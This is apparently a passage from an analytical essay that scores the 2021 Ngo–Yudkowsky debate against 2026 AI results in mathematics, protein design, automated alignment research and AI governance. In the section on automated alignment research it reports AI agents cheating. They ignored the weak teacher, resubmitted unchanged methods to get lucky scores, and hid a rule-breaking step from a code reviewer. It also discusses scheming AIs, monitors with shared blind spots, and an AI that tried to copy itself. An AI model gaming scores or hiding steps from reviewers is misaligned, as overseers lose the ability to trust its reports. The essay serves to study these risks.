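The proof's length is a poor guide to its depth. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately, and a clumsy first proof can still contain a deep idea. The experts Quanta Magazine consulted could not make sense of the outline he published. It is fair to say that AI can do the mathematics, as Ngo forecast, but whether it does so "shallowly" will remain open until somebody understands the proof.

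### Biology and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky imagined an "AlphaFold 3" in 2021, and Google DeepMind released a real one in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules. AI also designs proteins now. A researcher specifies, say, a target for the protein to stick to, a program generates candidates, and a laboratory makes and tests a batch. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold.

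These narrow systems are doing valuable science, as Ngo predicted, but they are far from the pivotal act he and Yudkowsky were debating. In Yudkowsky's version, proteins build a factory, the factory builds machines from materials other than protein, and the machines work reliably in the open world. Designing a protein that binds to a target is a small part of the first stage. Nobody has built the factory, and the later stages probably need new concepts of the kind Yudkowsky said AlphaFold couldn't invent or use.

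The record fits his view that the two are different orders of problem, but it could also be explained by proofs being easier to check than molecular machines. A computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it, and outsiders checked all 17 million lines of Alpöge's within a day. Checking a molecular machine means making it, which is slow and often fails for reasons unrelated to the idea. AI would therefore probably have reached the Riemann hypothesis first even if nanotechnology took no deeper thought.

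Yudkowsky comes close to granting this in his reaction to the proof, where he wrote that its methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". But a problem can be deep even when its answers are easy to test. Parts of mathematics may already be like this, with answers that people can test quickly and easily but progress that needs new concepts.

### General models, run as agents

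Ngo's hope depended on the successful systems being narrow. The protein programs are narrow, but Claude, which worked on the Riemann hypothesis, also holds conversations and writes software.

In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a lesser new result along the way. It offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work, and Claude produced a Lean version with another member of staff.

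Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the transcript of one sub-agent, a copy of Claude working on part of a larger job. Another copy of Claude had instructed it to develop a particular idea for limiting where the zeta function's zeros can lie. The sub-agent found that the idea didn't work. It then used the same mathematical object in reverse to claim a result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. This took three hours and 34 minutes and 53 uses of software tools, without network access.

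Yudkowsky's forecast about computing power has held up better than Ngo's. Yudkowsky expected AI to use "more and more of it", which Ngo doubted, and one copy of a model assigning work to others for hours at a time fits that expectation well. The sub-agent also discarded the approach behind the earlier questions and found a better one. This was a modest version of a step that Yudkowsky had listed on the way to nanotechnology, and that he gave in 2021 as an example of thinking with "an un-GPT-3-like quality of depth".

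His forecast about layers is harder to score. The models of 2026 descend from GPT-3, but besides making them larger, developers train them by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers and let them reason at length and use tools before they answer. He had said that more layers *alone* would not be enough, so his forecast allows for much of this.

The August episode provides little evidence about safety. The agent's behavior looks harmless, even considerate, but an agent working on a mathematics problem without network access has few opportunities to do damage. The episode does undercut one sign of danger that Yudkowsky proposed. He had asked why an AI deep enough to invent nanotechnology wouldn't notice that the world contains humans. Claude has noticed them, since it recommends a human referee. But language models learned about people from their training text long before they could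 prove anything new, so noticing humans can't mark the point at which scientific thinking becomes deep.

### Which results separate the two views

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, since both had said in advance that they could accept it. The same is true of the October manuscripts, to the extent that they show AI doing mathematics rather than natural science. The speed of the change doesn't help much either. The Riemann proof came six months after the unit distance result, which suggests that AI can go from competent to extraordinary quickly, at least in mathematics, but Ngo's third step relied on this and Yudkowsky had always believed it.

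The AI systems that have succeeded at mathematics are general ones, which counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had claimed that the systems people found first would not keep their abilities separate. This is only moderate evidence, because AI companies build general models for commercial reasons and would have done so even if a narrow prover could have managed just as well.

Ngo can cite the order of events as support, since he expected AIs to overtake people at abstract research before they overtook them at gaining power, and a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis has not gained power. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AIs that could talk like people and run their own corporations but were not much good at science. Williams raises the opposite possibility, of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle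 to plan a wedding. If that turns out to be the lasting pattern, it would favour Ngo quite strongly.

Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning. He called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. This is consistent with his 2021 comment, since a canary gives warning before the danger becomes fatal. But in 2021 he cited the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something an AI might do *without* getting near a pivotal act, and nobody reading that comment would have taken such a proof for a warning sign. He had pictured a shallow mind that learned proofs by playing against itself. The general methods behind Claude are easier to worry about, because he expects them to work on AI research too.

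Yudkowsky's fallback claim is that an AI able to do real science is probably no longer shallow enough to be safe. As it stands, no scientific achievement could count against this claim. A failure can be explained by saying the problem was deep, and a success by saying either that the problem was shallow or that the AI has become deep. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this when he said that the things AI does surprisingly early will tend to be those that needed surprisingly little depth. He may still be right, but testing the claim requires a way to measure depth or danger without relying on the scientific results.

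One way to test this disagreement is to measure transfer. If scientific ability draws on the same machinery as planning and manipulating people, then training a model harder on mathematics should also make it better at those things, even with no training in them. If Ngo is right, the gains should mostly stay within mathematics and neighbouring fields. Released models provide poor evidence because their developers train them on nearly everything at once. A laboratory could instead take two copies of one model and give only one of them extra training in mathematics. A large gain in manipulation would support Yudkowsky, while a small one would support Ngo for models of that size, though Yudkowsky could reply that transfer begins at some greater depth of ability.

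## Would the results be enough to end the danger?

Even if Ngo is right that AIs could become superb scientists while staying too limited to take over the world, somebody would still have to use their results to stop everyone else from building an AI that could. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested three ways to do this. AIs might solve the alignment problem, help the United States and China check that neither was secretly racing ahead, or produce evidence that would frighten leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky thought each would either fail to stop anyone or require an AI that was already dangerous.

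### Asking an AI to solve alignment

Ngo thought that alignment research, like other science, needs relatively little agency, so AIs could become very good at it before they became dangerous.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could trust an AI to solve alignment should use it for some easier pivotal act first. He thought designing nanomachines was lethally dangerous work for an AI, but solving alignment would be worse, because the AI would have to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail". More generally, he worried about subjects that make dangerous strategies easy to find once an AI understands them. If anyone ever found a workable way to align an AI, he expected it to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from such subjects. That would be hard in alignment research, which is about AIs and the people who control them.

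He also thought the proposal was circular. He could imagine an AI slightly smarter than people ending the danger only by building a friendly superintelligence, and an AI that people could trust to do that would already be aligned.

The problem is less circular if people can check the AI's work, since they don't need to trust a researcher whose results they can verify. They could also use each AI to help align a slightly stronger one. So a lot depends on how well people can judge alignment research they didn't do themselves.

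Even a correct solution wouldn't end the danger by itself, because a careless developer could ignore it. It would end the danger only if it were so cheap and convenient that every developer used it, or if the first developer to have it then built a much stronger AI and used that for a pivotal act.

### What AI alignment researchers had done by 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial of something like Ngo's proposal. The AIs worked on how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves, with a weak model standing in for the people. The weak model teaches a stronger one by example, and the score is the share of the gap between them that the strong model recovers:

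score = (strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

This result is impressive, but it didn't carry over very well. The best method, which Claude had developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's normal training system. Much of the 0.97 probably came from quirks of the two small models in the experiment.

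A second study came closer to ordinary alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Claude proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each kind of behavior was the geometric mean of three to five public tests (for three tests, the cube root of the product of their scores), so a method that did nothing for one test scored zero, however well it did on the others.

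Claude's best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from training against only one test didn't generalise, which suggests that the variety of tests was important.

Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, against 20% for proposals from human safety researchers. This comparison is less informative than it looks. Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the human figure is an average over six people. The 28 researchers who took part each had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they couldn't see its score and revise it. The same report puts Claude's best method on deception only 20% ahead of the best human one.

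In the result most relevant to Ngo's proposal, a weaker AI helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

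These AIs write programs that train other AIs, so they are already doing one of the two things Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines. They have done it without catastrophe, which shows that writing AI code isn't lethal at every level of ability. But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI able to solve the whole problem, so this doesn't refute him. On flattery, 98% of Claude's proposals were versions of one published technique. Ngo can reasonably say that AI is speeding up alignment research while it is still fairly safe, but so far it has mostly refined ideas that people already had.

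Some of the AIs also cheated. In the first study, one had to get a strong model to learn mathematics from a weak teacher. It found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. In the second, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some AIs resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a rule-breaking step from the program that reviewed their code. The researchers caught these cases partly because the AIs' written reasoning tended to reveal what they were doing, which may not be true of future models.

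### When nobody can grade the research

In both studies, the AI had a number to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important parts of alignment research have no such number. Their argument applies even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

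They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe to use. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to a superintelligence. People are bad at this kind of judgment. If developers train AIs to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

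Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that five tests would each miss a scheming AI one time in five. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five if they share a blind spot. Studies by copies of one model, with the same training and habits, are more likely to share a blind spot than studies by different people. A laboratory could therefore have thousands of individually sound results and still be far too confident.

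This is a more serious problem for Ngo's proposal than Yudkowsky's objection, because the plan could fail even if the AI scientist is as safe and unambitious as Ngo hopes. Bowkis and colleagues don't show that failure is likely, however. They give reasons to expect hidden errors but don't estimate how often those errors would be fatal, and human alignment research has many of the same problems. Two possible solutions are to train AIs on problems people can grade and hope the skill carries over, and to break the hard judgments into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think both need a lot more work.

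### Watching rivals and frightening leaders

Yudkowsky had two objections to monitoring. Countries would not accept monitoring thorough enough to work, and the kind they would accept could not prevent disaster once the knowledge of how to build AGI had spread. He added that the AI would hardly be contributing anything, so if monitoring were enough, governments could start now. (He asked readers not to try, because he thought it would backfire.)

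An AI could contribute more than this suggests by acting as an inspector. Countries often refuse inspections because inspectors learn secrets. An AI inspector might read a rival's code, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and delete everything else. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, which is another alignment problem, but a much smaller one than building a trustworthy superintelligence. The inspector would not do much about Yudkowsky's other point, since it would not help at a site nobody has declared.

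As for frightening leaders, Yudkowsky said that an AI able to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would be practising superhuman manipulation, which he called "just about the worst domain to try to align". This is a good reply to the idea of asking an AI to write whatever will persuade a president, but Ngo had also mentioned demonstrations and proofs. If researchers show a leader an AI that lied to its developers and tried to copy itself, the behavior persuades the leader, so no AI needs to be good at persuasion.

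Such evidence might not be enough, because a leader can believe that AI may kill everyone and still want other countries to stop first. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed these two ideas in only a few messages. Ngo preferred to discuss how minds work, because he thought he, and probably Yudkowsky, had more to add there than on geopolitics.

### The claim that weak pivotal acts don't exist

A *weak pivotal act* is one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out or make possible. Ngo's three suggestions were all attempts to find one. By June 2022, Yudkowsky was saying flatly that none exist.

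He reasoned that stopping everyone in the world from building something takes a lot of power, particularly when some of the people who want to build it are about as capable as those trying to stop them. As in 2021, he assumed that people couldn't do this without an AI to work out something they couldn't work out themselves. He thought an AI that could do so would be too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. A less capable system might be useful, but he thought some other company would still destroy the world a few months later.

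The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the step from "people can't do this" to "an AI that can do this is dangerous". AlphaFold predicted protein structures that biologists had failed to work out for decades, and it poses almost no danger. So safe AIs can do some things that people can't. Yudkowsky has to claim that none of these things would be enough to end the danger, and his evidence is that people have looked for one that would be and haven't found it. That is evidence, though not proof, and its strength depends on how hard they looked and on what AIs could do at the time.

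He had allowed for exceptions himself in 2021, when he said that he would drop everything to pursue a pivotal act that needed only a mathematical proof. But there is no sign of a pivotal act that needs only a proof, so AI's success in mathematics hasn't brought a weak pivotal act much closer.

The claim also covers only single acts, and several weaker measures might together achieve what none could alone. For example, controls on chips could delay dangerous AI by five years, during which AI-assisted research makes alignment easier and demonstrations of misbehaving AIs make stricter controls acceptable. Yudkowsky answers that delay doesn't remove the threat unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. That is true if nobody uses the delay. But if each measure makes the next one easier, their combined effect could be much larger than their separate effects suggest, though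 this would take a good deal of luck and competence.

### Could governments control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons?

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent the last 45 minutes of their 4 October discussion on politics. Ngo imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s, looking at the trend in technology and predicting that people would be building atomic bombs in their back yards within 30 years of the first one. That Yudkowsky would have called a description of what actually happened "insanely optimistic". Ngo admitted that he couldn't have answered him at the time, because the answer depended on details of uranium enrichment that nobody knew yet. He expected the details of AI to provide similar opportunities for control.

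Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but said this was because of particular facts about them: not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges stayed difficult to build, the great powers didn't want anyone else to have the bomb, and nobody gains from starting a nuclear war. He didn't accept that complicated things are generally easier for governments to control.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that bombs don't produce "streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" when someone turns up the stream too far. Ngo objected that nuclear power is a stream of gold. Yudkowsky later answered that nuclear plants are more like narrow AI, because building more of them creates more wealth without any unmarked point at which the world ends. He said he would be a lot more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI brought no extra wealth, AGI depended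 entirely on hardware, and the setting that destroyed the world were clearly labeled.

I think the difference in incentives is the hardest of these for Ngo to answer. A country can still get rich after giving up nuclear weapons, but it may believe that giving up more capable AI means losing most of its future growth.

Shulman gave a less encouraging example, the treaty banning biological weapons. It had no provisions for verification because the great powers didn't care much about the weapons, and the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements did have verification, and Shulman said it worked. He suggested that the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles, after which everyone would keep building AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

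The Bletchley Declaration looks a lot like what Shulman described. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It recognises that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promises cooperation on understanding the risks, but it sets no binding limits and has no means of enforcement. Weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones, but the biological weapons treaty opened for signature in 1972 and still has no inspection system.

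### The chip supply chain

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about chips. He and Ngo had disagreed in the margins of Ngo's written case about how much effort it would take to keep other countries from leading in AI. Yudkowsky dismissed the comparison with banning chemical weapons as "politically crazy talk", because nobody was making a fortune from equipment for chemical weapons. He compared an AI ban to a ban on advanced metalworking, which he said would probably require military threats against former allies.

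Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, but he thought the metalworking comparison went too far. Metalworking happens everywhere, while all the most advanced chips come through a single supply chain. That chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines for printing circuits have more than 100,000 parts. China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own supply chain and had failed. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world could replace them in ten years but not in two.

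Yudkowsky accepted that guess. He had thought that controlling AI chips would take international cooperation on the scale of the Second World War, but now thought that the scale of the First World War might be enough, at least until other countries built their own supply chains.

Controls on chips also weaken as software improves. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44 over seven years. At that rate, a project that needs 44,000 chips today would need 1,000 in seven years and about 23 in fourteen. Yudkowsky thought governments could keep control for the first seven years if AGI were otherwise like nuclear weapons. He feared governments would have to control individual chips after a change in methods as large as the arrival of deep learning.

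The United States has since used the supply chain in this way, but for a different purpose. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This supports Ngo's view that a powerful country can restrict others' access to AI. It does little to end the danger, because American companies can keep developing AI, and a country trying to win a race has less reason to accept limits on itself.

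Ngo was less optimistic than he might seem in this part of the debate. He wrote that governments and society would likely put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, and that it was plausible but not likely that they would match the effort on climate change. He then concluded that the measures he had in mind needed more than this, and that AI risk was higher than he had thought when the debate began.

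### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI now wants governments to stop the race altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an example treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research until development could continue safely. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

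Yudkowsky's argument about delay supports limiting both training and research, since a limit on chips alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. But the proposal fits awkwardly with his 2021 reason for needing an AI to perform a pivotal act. He said then that unaided people didn't seem able to do anything sufficient, yet a treaty that held would be sufficient, and people could sign it without AI's help.

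Yudkowsky had said that one of the levels of government effort in Ngo's list would buy significant time, but that governments would never come close to it. A person can believe this and still call for a treaty, because they may think it is a better bet than aligning a superintelligence on the first attempt.

A halt would also make Ngo's original proposal easier to carry out. AI-assisted alignment research would no longer have to produce a solution within the three months to two years that Yudkowsky allowed for the first developer's lead. Researchers could spend years using existing AIs to check results and look for shared blind spots. They still couldn't safely test a superintelligence by letting it loose, so the extra time would help only if they found another way to tell whether it was aligned.
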